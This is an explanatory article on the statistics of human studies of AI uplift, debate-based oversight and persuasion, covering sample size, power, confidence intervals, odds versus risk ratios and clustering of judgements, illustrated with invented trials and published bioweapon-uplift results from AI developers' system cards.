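# Sample size, preregistration and analysis choices in human studies of AI uplift and oversight

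## What these studies measure and the statistics behind them

Researchers who study the safety of AI systems run experiments on people as well as tests on the systems. A company can find out whether its chatbot answers exam questions about viruses by asking it those questions. The direct way to find out whether a student gets further in laboratory work with that chatbot than with a search engine is to give some students the chatbot and others the search engine, then compare their progress. Experiments on people are also the direct way to study how well someone judges an argument between two AI systems, or how a few minutes of discussing immigration with one affects a person's views.

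AI companies and governments draw on such experiments when they decide which models to release and which safeguards to require. Many of the experiments are small, which makes it easy to read too much or too little into their results. How strongly a result supports a conclusion depends on how many people took part, what the researchers counted as success, which comparison they ran and when they chose it.

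### Three families of experiment

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with using only the other tools available to them. Human uplift studies usually measure it by randomly assigning participants to work with or without AI. In biology and cybersecurity, the participants are mostly students and volunteers, who stand in for the attackers researchers cannot recruit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people of differing skill, run for the UK's AI Security Institute. Both trials randomized access to leading AI models and measured whether people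 completed practical tasks. Other studies measure a score, as in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), where experts graded written plans without knowing who had used a model.

Not everyone defines "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute ties it to harm by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also suggests improvement, but uplift is negative when people do worse with an AI system than without it.

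Oversight experiments test scalable oversight, meaning methods to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. The participants are judges without expertise in the subject, and the researchers vary the kind of help they get. In debate, two advisers argue opposite answers before the judge; in consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer. In the usual set-up, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, the consultant argues for the correct answer in half of the cases, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers know the right answer and measure accuracy by counting how often the judge picks it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected verdicts from 507 people, who each judged one debate or consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment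 of Controversial Claims* (2025), each participant judged several sessions. Every judge in such an experiment may have AI help, in which case the experiment compares ways of arranging that help.

Persuasion experiments recruit members of the public, typically through online survey panels, and randomize whether they talk with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. Researchers often also randomize the model and its persuasion strategy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100 before and immediately after seeing the AI's arguments. Attitudes reported seconds after a conversation are a weak guide to behaviour, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, including donations of a bonus payment.

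The control condition needs as much thought as the chatbot because it determines which effect a study measures. Control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with the AI about travel, so both groups had the experience of using a chatbot. For one issue in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people watched an unrelated video and others watched a video of a human advocate. Comparing the chatbot with the unrelated video measures its whole effect, while comparing it with the advocate's video measures only its advantage over the advocate, and either difference could be large while the other is near zero.

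### Arms and comparisons

An arm is one of the groups to which researchers randomly assign participants. They randomize because people who choose to use AI probably differ from people who don't. For example, they may be more motivated or better with computers. Random assignment breaks the link between such traits and the arm, so any remaining differences are due to chance, which statistics can quantify. Arms can differ in size. *DeliberationBench* assigned three quarters of its participants to the treatment and a quarter to the control. A study can also have more than two arms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a condition in which the AI does the task alone, to separate people who work with a model from people who only relay its output.

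A between-person comparison compares one arm with another. In a within-person comparison, the same people work under both conditions. This makes the estimate more precise by removing differences in skill between people, but the order of the conditions can bias it. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gave 62 employees an hour of hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour of different challenges with the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone used the model second, the estimate also includes any effects of practice, tiredness and differences in difficulty between the two sets of challenges.

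Gupta and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised with AI on the second, another planned without AI and did not revise, and a third planned with AI from the start. The researchers compared groups for plans written from scratch, and compared the same people's plans across the two days for revision. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the second-day change combines the benefit of using AI with the benefit of revising. In at least one subject area, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to treat them as measures of the same quantity.

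### An invented trial with 80 people

Suppose researchers randomly assign 80 novices to two arms of 40 and give both arms the same task. In the arm without AI, 12 novices succeed, compared with 18 in the arm with AI. Statisticians call the probability of an outcome its "risk", even when the outcome is a success, so the risks here are 30% and 45%. Researchers commonly compare risks in three ways.

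| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 45% − 30% | 15 points | −6 to +36 points |
| Risk ratio | 45% ÷ 30% | 1.5 | 0.84 to 2.69 |
| Odds ratio | (18 ÷ 22) ÷ (12 ÷ 28) | 1.91 | 0.76 to 4.79 |

The risk difference here means 15 more successes for every 100 people who get AI. The risk ratio expresses the same gap as a multiple, but it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both a doubling. Odds are successes divided by failures. Many regression models produce odds ratios directly, and Hong and colleagues reported them for how far people advanced through laboratory procedures. Unless success is rare, an odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so reading 1.91 as "almost twice as likely to succeed" considerably overstates the invented result.

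Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. When people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign of a new capability. This rule makes sense for true rates but is unreliable for counts from a small trial. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a no-AI arm of 40 people would still have no successes about 13% of the time, and one lucky success in the AI arm would then be treated as a sign of a new capability.

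Speed ratios need similar care. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Randomization made the full arms comparable, but not necessarily the finishers, because AI may have helped slower people finish who would otherwise not have been counted.

Now the interval. If the researchers could rerun the trial many times with fresh participants, the difference would bounce around, and the standard error is the typical size of the bounce. For two proportions the estimate is

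√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 points. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate: 15 ± 21, hence −6 to +36. The 95% describes the method. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that over many valid studies 95% of such intervals contain the true effect, while any single interval either contains it or doesn't. A statement like "there is a 95% probability that the effect lies in this range" requires a Bayesian credible interval, which combines the data with a prior, an assumption made beforehand about which effects are plausible. Hong and colleagues used credible intervals when they pooled evidence across tasks.

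The best estimate from the invented trial is that AI raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with slight harm or a very large benefit. They do not show that AI made no difference, because a gain of 30 points, which would double the success rate, is as far from the estimate as zero is. The estimate is also an average over the group, so the trial cannot show which individuals AI helped or whether it hindered some of them.

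The result also doesn't automatically extend to other people, tasks or models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result that makes these limits visible. For the invented trial, the statement would read roughly, "Among these novices, on this task, assignment to AI access changed the success rate by an estimated 15 points (95% interval −6 to +36) compared with working without AI, over the period of the study." It should also name the AI system, because an estimate that is sound for the systems tested may not hold for newer ones. Participants in RAND's cyber trial almost never completed its harder challenges, even with chatbots from 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, which solved each in under an hour with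 little human guidance.

### P-values and the two kinds of error

A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect. If AI access did nothing, the same 30 people in the invented trial would have succeeded in either arm, and chance alone put 18 of them in one arm and 12 in the other. Random assignment would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 25% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. A common approximation based on the normal curve gives 17%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 5%, and both values are well above that.

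A one-sided test counts only gaps in the direction the researchers care about, here those favouring AI, which halves the p-value to about 12%. Greenland and colleagues consider this legitimate when the question itself has a direction, as "does AI help novices?" does. The choice of test can still determine whether a result is significant at the usual 5% threshold. Had 21 people succeeded with AI instead of 18, Fisher's test would give 3.4% one-sided and 7% two-sided. Researchers could therefore get a significant result by picking a side after seeing the data. Preregistration, a dated record of the plan made before data collection, is partly meant to prevent this.

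People often misread p-values. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found errors in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers. A common error would be to read the 25% above as the probability that AI has no effect. This is wrong because the calculation already assumes that AI has no effect.

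Another mistake is to infer that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. Carro and colleagues report that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while with consultancy it fell from 51.25% to 48.75% (p = 1.0). Each p-value concerns the change within one set-up, so the pair doesn't show that debate beats consultancy. Greenland and colleagues point out that results on opposite sides of the 5% threshold need not differ from each other, and that the difference between them has to be tested directly.

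A significance test can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error occurs when researchers declare an effect that doesn't exist. With a 5% threshold, and if the test's assumptions hold, this happens in at most 5% of trials of a system that has no effect. A Type II error occurs when the effect is real but the test fails to reach significance. How often this happens depends on the size of the true effect and the size of the study. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error when there is a real effect. If AI does raise success rates in the invented trial, its researchers have made a Type II error, and they couldn't tell from their data.

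*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot, argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description of how people use AI rather than formal statistical tests, partly because regulators and developers do not currently need a single go-or-no-go answer from them. That is sensible advice for a pilot, but it already looks dated as a rule for the field, because Gupta and colleagues have applied a go-or-no-go rule to an unreleased model. Their rule required both statistical significance and a gain of at least a tenth of the measurement scale, and the findings informed decisions about safeguards and release. The invented trial would meet the size requirement but not the significance requirement, which is a common problem for small studies.

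### How large the studies are

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available picture of the field's size. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, held in the summer of 2025, about 16 human uplift studies, 15 of them randomized trials. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three exceeded 1,000. A trial of 110 people with two equal arms would have 55 per arm. At the success rates of the invented trial, its 95% interval would run from about −3 to +33 percentage points, still too wide to distinguish no effect from a doubling of the success rate.

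These figures describe a sample of practitioners' studies, and no complete count exists. Paskov and colleagues found their interviewees through published work and personal referrals; they approached 53 people, and 16 took part. Biology was the largest subject, with six studies, but the set also covers software engineering and medicine, so the median is no guide to the typical oversight or persuasion experiment. Nine of the studies were already public and four were under review. The practitioners did not expect the other three to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and the number of other unpublished trials the companies hold is unknown.

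## Sample size, power and the width of intervals

The hypothetical trial of 80 people produced an interval running from slight harm to a very large benefit. Its researchers could have foreseen this if, before recruiting anyone, they had chosen the size of effect they wanted to detect and calculated how many people they would need.

### How many people a trial needs

Take two arms of n people each, with true success rates p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

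√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares significance when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference sat exactly on that line, about half of all repeated trials would land beyond it, so the power would be 50%. Most researchers aim for 80%. On a normal curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true difference therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

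n per arm = (z_α + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where z_α is the 1.96 and z_power is the 0.84. In words, take the required distance in standard errors and square it, multiply by the amount of chance variation in the two arms, and divide by the square of the difference to be detected.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20%. The formula gives

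2.80² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 196

people per arm, or 392 in all. Raising the power to 90% takes 263 per arm. A one-sided test brings the number down to 155, and Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the normal approximation, needs roughly 20 more than the 196.

The required sample size varies inversely with the square of the difference, so small effects need large samples. Detecting a rise from 10% to only 15% takes 683 people per arm. The starting rate matters just as much. Detecting a doubling takes about 2,300 people per arm if the rate starts at 1%, but 20 if it starts at 40%. A trial of a task that almost nobody completes can therefore be large by the standards of the field and still have little chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate.

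For the invented trial's rates of 30% and 45%, the formula gives a required sample size of 160 people per arm. The trial had 40 per arm, which gave it 29% power. That sample size would have been about enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60%.

The sample size formula should use the smallest effect that would change a decision. Researchers sometimes use a pilot's estimate instead, but that estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and a twofold error makes the required sample wrong by a factor of four. Calculating power after a trial from the effect it found adds no information beyond the p-value, because the p-value already determines the result.

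### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Budgets and deadlines often fix the number of people before anyone does this calculation. Researchers can then start from that number and calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the trial can detect with a chosen power, here 80%. For a score, the natural unit is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the arm's average. With n people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

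| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Share of the no-AI arm that the average AI user would outscore | Smallest detectable rise from a 30% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 89% | to 83% |
| 25 | 0.79 | 79% | to 67% |
| 75 | 0.46 | 68% | to 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 55% | to 36% |

OpenAI's 100-person study of 2024 had about 25 people per arm in each comparison of experts or students, and the 153-person laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 75 per arm. Only the largest persuasion experiments reach the last row. The figure for ten people is slightly too low, because researchers must also estimate the standard deviation from the same few scores. Using a t-test to allow for this raises the figure to about 1.3.

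A trial can detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but less reliably. Its power is 50% for an effect 70% as large as the minimum. Readers can calculate the minimum from a published 95% interval for a difference by multiplying half the interval's width by 2.80 ÷ 1.96, or about 1.43. In the invented trial, the interval of ±21 points corresponds to a minimum of 30 points.

### Ten people in each arm

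Suppose 3 of 10 people succeed without AI and 7 of 10 succeed with it. The risk ratio is 2.3, which sounds like strong evidence. Statisticians usually compute the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where its standard error is

√(1/7 − 1/10 + 1/3 − 1/10) ≈ 0.53.

Converting back means dividing and multiplying the ratio by 2.8, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 6.5. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.18. With three successes in the no-AI arm, the trial would reach significance only if at least nine of the ten people with AI succeeded.

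Some trials have been even smaller. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). With an even split, Fisher's test would give a significant result for a pass-or-fail outcome only if all four people with Claude succeeded at a task and all four without it failed. Everyone in the pilot did surprisingly well at the fairly basic procedures, with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but it rightly treated the pilot as weak evidence in either direction and helped to fund a larger laboratory study.

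### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

Only large estimates can be significant in a small trial. If the true effect is modest, an underpowered trial therefore reaches significance only when chance inflates its estimate.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named two errors that result. A type M (magnitude) error is an exaggerated estimate, and a type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. Both are easy to calculate for a trial like the invented one, with 40 people per arm and a 30% success rate without AI.

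| True gain from AI | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 25 points | 5.0 times | 10% |
| 10 points | 16% | 26 points | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 15 points | 29% | 28 points | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 30 points | 81% | 34 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

In the second row, the true gain is 10 points and the standard error is 10.6 points. An estimate must exceed 1.96 × 10.6 ≈ 21 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least double the true gain. Those estimates average 26 points. The average significant estimate barely changes between the first row and the third, although the true effect triples. A significant estimate of about 25 points in a trial of this size is therefore a poor guide to the effect's size.

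The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance. If researchers published every trial, and readers gave each estimate the same attention regardless of its p-value, the errors would average out. In uplift research they may not, because the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected some of their trials to remain unpublished.

### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

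Developers publish some of the smallest trials in system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, but it left out older work such as Meta's hacking study.

The Claude Opus 4 system card, from May 2025, describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the internet-only average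 and reported uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

It compared these ratios with two thresholds. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Whether the trial could place a model on one side of a threshold depends on the intervals around the ratios, which Anthropic's text does not give. Nor does the text define the ± figures. They could be standard deviations of individual scores, half-widths of 95% intervals, or standard errors, and the choice makes a great difference. With nine people per group, the rough intervals are:

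| If ± means | Claude Opus 4 (2.53) | Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| standard deviation of scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

On every reading, the interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8, so the trial could not show that the model was below the lower threshold. Even on the most favourable reading, if the true ratio were 2.53, a trial would need about 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes 2.8. The result for Sonnet 4 is clearly below 2.8 only on the most favourable reading.

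Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because the ratio divides by its low average. If those eight to ten people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same scores with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 2.9, which is above the threshold.

The control average also meant that the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, could not be reached. Scores could not exceed 100%, so with a control average of 25%, the ratio would have been only 4 even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

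Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 was nevertheless sensible. The estimate was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the risk, and released the model with stricter safeguards. The trial gave weaker support for Anthropic's judgment that Sonnet 4 did not need them, but that judgment was also based on other evidence, including tests by biosecurity specialists who found that the model did not help enough to increase harm significantly.

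### Trials with experts

In a harder test described in Anthropic's later cards, biologists with doctorates write a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory procedure) for a difficult virology task. Graders score each protocol and count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains. Any one of these failures would make the procedure fail.

| Model and date of card | People with and without the model | Result with the model | Threshold for concern |
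|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 10 and 11 | 1.97 times the control score; 5.8 failures | more than 2 times, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 and 6 | 6.6 failures | fewer than 1.8 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 and 6 | 4.3 failures | fewer than 1.8 failures |

The average score with Opus 4.5 was 1.97 times the average without it, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had preregistered. People using the model averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies about 0.34 without it. If one of the ten people using the model had scored 0.1 higher, the ratio would have reached 2. Distinguishing a true ratio of 1.97 from 2 would take more than 6,000 people per arm, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which is one way to read the ± figure from the earlier trial. Three months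 later, Anthropic restated the average score for Opus 4.5 as 0.61. That change of about 0.06 is several times the 0.01 increase that would have brought the ratio to 2.

None of this makes 2 a bad threshold. A trial with ten people per arm can support a decision when its estimate is far from 2. When the estimate is close to 2, a decision based on the estimate alone depends largely on chance.

The failure counts give an example of each case. Anthropic first preregistered that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal. In the card for Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, saying this better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but it did affect the verdict on Mythos Preview, whose users averaged 4.3, between the new threshold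 and the old one.

Twelve biologists are enough to show that protocols written with Mythos Preview typically have more than 1.8 critical failures. According to Anthropic, the best of the twelve protocols had two. If half of all such biologists could get below 1.8 with this model, the chance that none of twelve would is about 1 in 4,000. But the average of 4.3 is too close to the 4.5 threshold for a group of this size to show which side of it the model falls on. The conclusion that Mythos Preview fell short of the level of concern therefore depends more on the choice of threshold than on the trial.

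Comparisons between models are even less reliable. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less useful for this task, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three, and a gap of one failure between groups of ten could be chance. Unequal group sizes also reduce precision. Comparing twelve people with the model to six without is about as precise as comparing eight to eight, with a minimum detectable effect of 1.4 standard deviations. Anthropic reports that people using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, which is good evidence that the model helped but weak evidence of how much.

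In a separate trial, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists between a group with Claude and a control group and asked them to devise novel biological workflows. The group with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group. Scores did not differ significantly between people using Opus 4.6 and people using the previous model, but with groups of about ten, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large.

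For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran a test that did not depend on an average. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have counted a single credible plan as a demonstration of notable capability if it owed much to the model and was distinguishable from the results of earlier models. Graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, but a group of ten could miss an uncommon success. If one such biologist in ten could produce a credible plan, a group of ten would contain at least one success only 65% of the time. Researchers would need 29 people to raise that to 95%.

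These limits matter more as models approach the thresholds. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

### Two larger effects, reported as odds ratios

Other researchers have found effects clearly distinguishable from zero. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). An interval that narrow requires at least about 130 independent results in each of two equal arms, more than ten times the size of the groups in Anthropic's trials.

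Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, criticized the "extremely small sample sizes" of earlier trials and tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. One arm could use several leading models from 2025, and the other had only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest task. The main result was that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

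Novices with AI scored higher than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts using the internet. On the eighth set, a long virology task, both groups did about equally well. The researchers suspect that AI helped less there because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. But only 15 people did the task, so the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

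The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it does not mean "4.16 times more accurate". Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. At 5%, the odds are 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and dividing this by 1.219 gives a probability of 18%, close to the reported figure. The gap between the odds ratio and the risk ratio grows quickly as the starting rate rises.

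| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

The same caution applies to the UK institute's odds ratio of 4.7. If 10% of people wrote a feasible protocol without AI, that would mean 34% did so with it, more than triple the share. If 50% did so without AI, it would mean 82% did so with it, less than double.

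Converting the interval from Zhang and colleagues in the same way, with accuracy without AI held at 5%, gives risk ratios from 2.4 to 5.3, which clearly rules out no effect. But if a developer had adopted Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8 and 5 for these tasks, the result would have been compatible with acceptable risk, significant additional risk and anything in between. A study needs far fewer people to show that AI helps than to show that it helps by more or less than a particular amount.

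### What keeps samples small

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, reports interviews with people who had run uplift studies. One obstacle they described was expense, since the experiments are long and use a lot of resources. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 or $50 an hour, depending on the task. At $50, a study of written tasks with two arms of 196 people working for 16 hours each, the time that Anthropic's experts had, would cost about $314,000 in participants' pay. Specialists would charge more, and expert graders would have to mark every protocol against a rubric, which had 96 points in the trial of Mythos Preview. But a leading AI company could afford this, so cost alone does not explain groups of ten. Cost could explain more in laboratory trials, where each participant also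 needs equipment, supplies and supervision, possibly for weeks.

Vetting participants is a harder problem to solve with money. To measure the most a model could contribute, developers remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. Anthropic describes giving this version to "trusted parties" in limited cases. Each additional participant gets access to a model without safeguards, spends days practising dangerous planning with it, and leaves with whatever they learned. A trial of 400 people would itself create a risk that a trial of 20 largely avoids.

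Some organizations respond by recruiting only people with security clearances, or their own employees. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this shrinks the pool and makes it less representative, because cleared specialists may know more biology than many attackers and AI company staff may be more technically skilled. Participants from one organization may also know each other and share answers. Laboratory work adds the risk of injury, and researchers may have to substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one for safety.

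A company that tests a model before release also has limited time to recruit and train participants and grade their work, and a longer trial may finish after a newer model has replaced the one under study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. They added it to the available models, but only 11% of participants used it.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can be valuable, but ask researchers to make clear what a trial does and does not have the power to show. Anthropic's cards could do this briefly by reporting the size of each group, an interval for each ratio, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. The Mythos Preview card gives exact group sizes, an improvement on the "8–10 participants" reported in 2025.

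Researchers can also get more information from each person. A detailed score usually provides more than a pass or fail. A test before the trial lets researchers adjust for differences in skill. If scores on that test have a correlation of 0.7 with scores in the trial, the adjustment halves the number of people needed. Another option is to give each person many tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten of the participants worked through 206 questions between them, with one or two people on most questions, and alternated between working with and without AI. This produced hundreds of answers from very few people, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of answers from different people.

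## What counts as one observation: judges, questions and repeated tasks

Researchers who study debate usually ask each judge many questions and put each question to many judges. This can produce 500 judgements from 20 people on 24 questions. These judgements are not independent, because many share a judge or a question, so knowing one result can help predict another. Statisticians call this clustering. The formulas for standard errors and sample size assume independent observations, so applying them as if the sample size were 500 would be a mistake.

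### The design effect

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates about short stories that the judges had not read. To find out how people did with no help, they ran a separate experiment in which judges saw only a question and two possible answers. They collected 480 judgements on 24 questions, an average of 20 per question, and 60% were correct.

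The 480 judgements are not independent, because judges who see the same question have the same clues. If the wrong answer sounds more like the plot of a science-fiction story, most of the 20 judges will choose it, and the twentieth judgement will add little to the first few. Treating the judgements as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from 56% to 64%, clearly better than guessing, but it would understate the uncertainty.

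The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how similar results within a cluster are. Here it is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between questions. It is 0 if every question is equally hard, and 1 if judges are either all right or all wrong on each question. If judges had an 82% chance of success on half the questions and a 38% chance on the other half, average accuracy would be 60% and ρ would be about 0.2.

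With m judgements per question, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1 is what an independent judgement would contribute, and each of the m − 1 other judgements on the same question adds ρ. With 20 judgements per question and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Dividing 480 by 4.8 gives an effective sample size of 100, so the 480 judgements carry as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error rises to 4.9 points and the interval widens to between 50% and 70%, so the experiment could barely distinguish unaided judges' accuracy from chance. The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.2, but it would have to be very small for the simple interval to be right.

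Adding judges does little to solve this problem.

| Questions | Judgements per question | Total judgements | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 100 |
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 109 |
| 24 | 200 | 4,800 | 118 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 171 |
| 96 | 5 | 480 | 267 |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 480 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120, however many people judge the same 24 questions. Spreading the original 480 judgements over 48 questions raises it above 120 without taking more of the judges' time.

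Good questions can be harder to find than judges. A person who has judged one question about a story knows something about the next, so Khan and colleagues used each story only once. After they also removed ambiguous and easy questions, 200 were left for all their experiments with people.

In a debate experiment with 24 questions on old science fiction, the questions are a sample, just as the judges are, because the questions stand in for others that people might one day need AI's help to answer. A researcher could ignore the variation between questions only if they cared about just those 24.

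### When judges and questions both repeat

Judges differ in skill, so their answers form clusters too. When each judge answers many questions and each question goes to many judges, the two kinds of cluster are crossed. If every judge answers every question, the variance of average accuracy is

σ² × [ρ_q / Q + ρ_j / J + (1 − ρ_q − ρ_j) / N],

where σ² is the variance of a single judgement, Q, J and N are the numbers of questions, judges and judgements, and ρ_q and ρ_j are the correlations within questions and within judges. One over the figure in square brackets is the effective sample size. Take 24 questions, 20 judges and correlations of 0.2 and 0.05. The effective sample size is 81. Doubling the number of judges raises it to 96, and doubling the number of questions raises it to 134.

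These figures apply to an average. The uncertainty in a comparison between debate and consultancy depends on how the researchers assign questions. If they use different questions for each, the full design effect applies, and an easier set for debate can look like a benefit of debate. If they use every question in both, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and an analysis that ignores the pairing may overstate the uncertainty.

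The benefit of debate may also vary from question to question. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. With 24 questions, this variation alone gives a standard error of 20 ÷ √24 ≈ 4.1 points, however many judges take part.

Researchers can account for differences between judges and between questions with a mixed model. A typical one predicts the log-odds of a correct answer by adding up an overall average, the effect of debate, the skill of the judge and the easiness of the question. It estimates the effect of debate as a single number, called a fixed effect. It treats the judges' skills and the questions' easiness as random effects, which are draws from two bell curves whose widths the model estimates. A fuller model also lets the effect of debate differ between judges and between questions. Leaving out the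 question terms amounts to assuming that any other set of questions would have given the same results, apart from chance in individual judgements.

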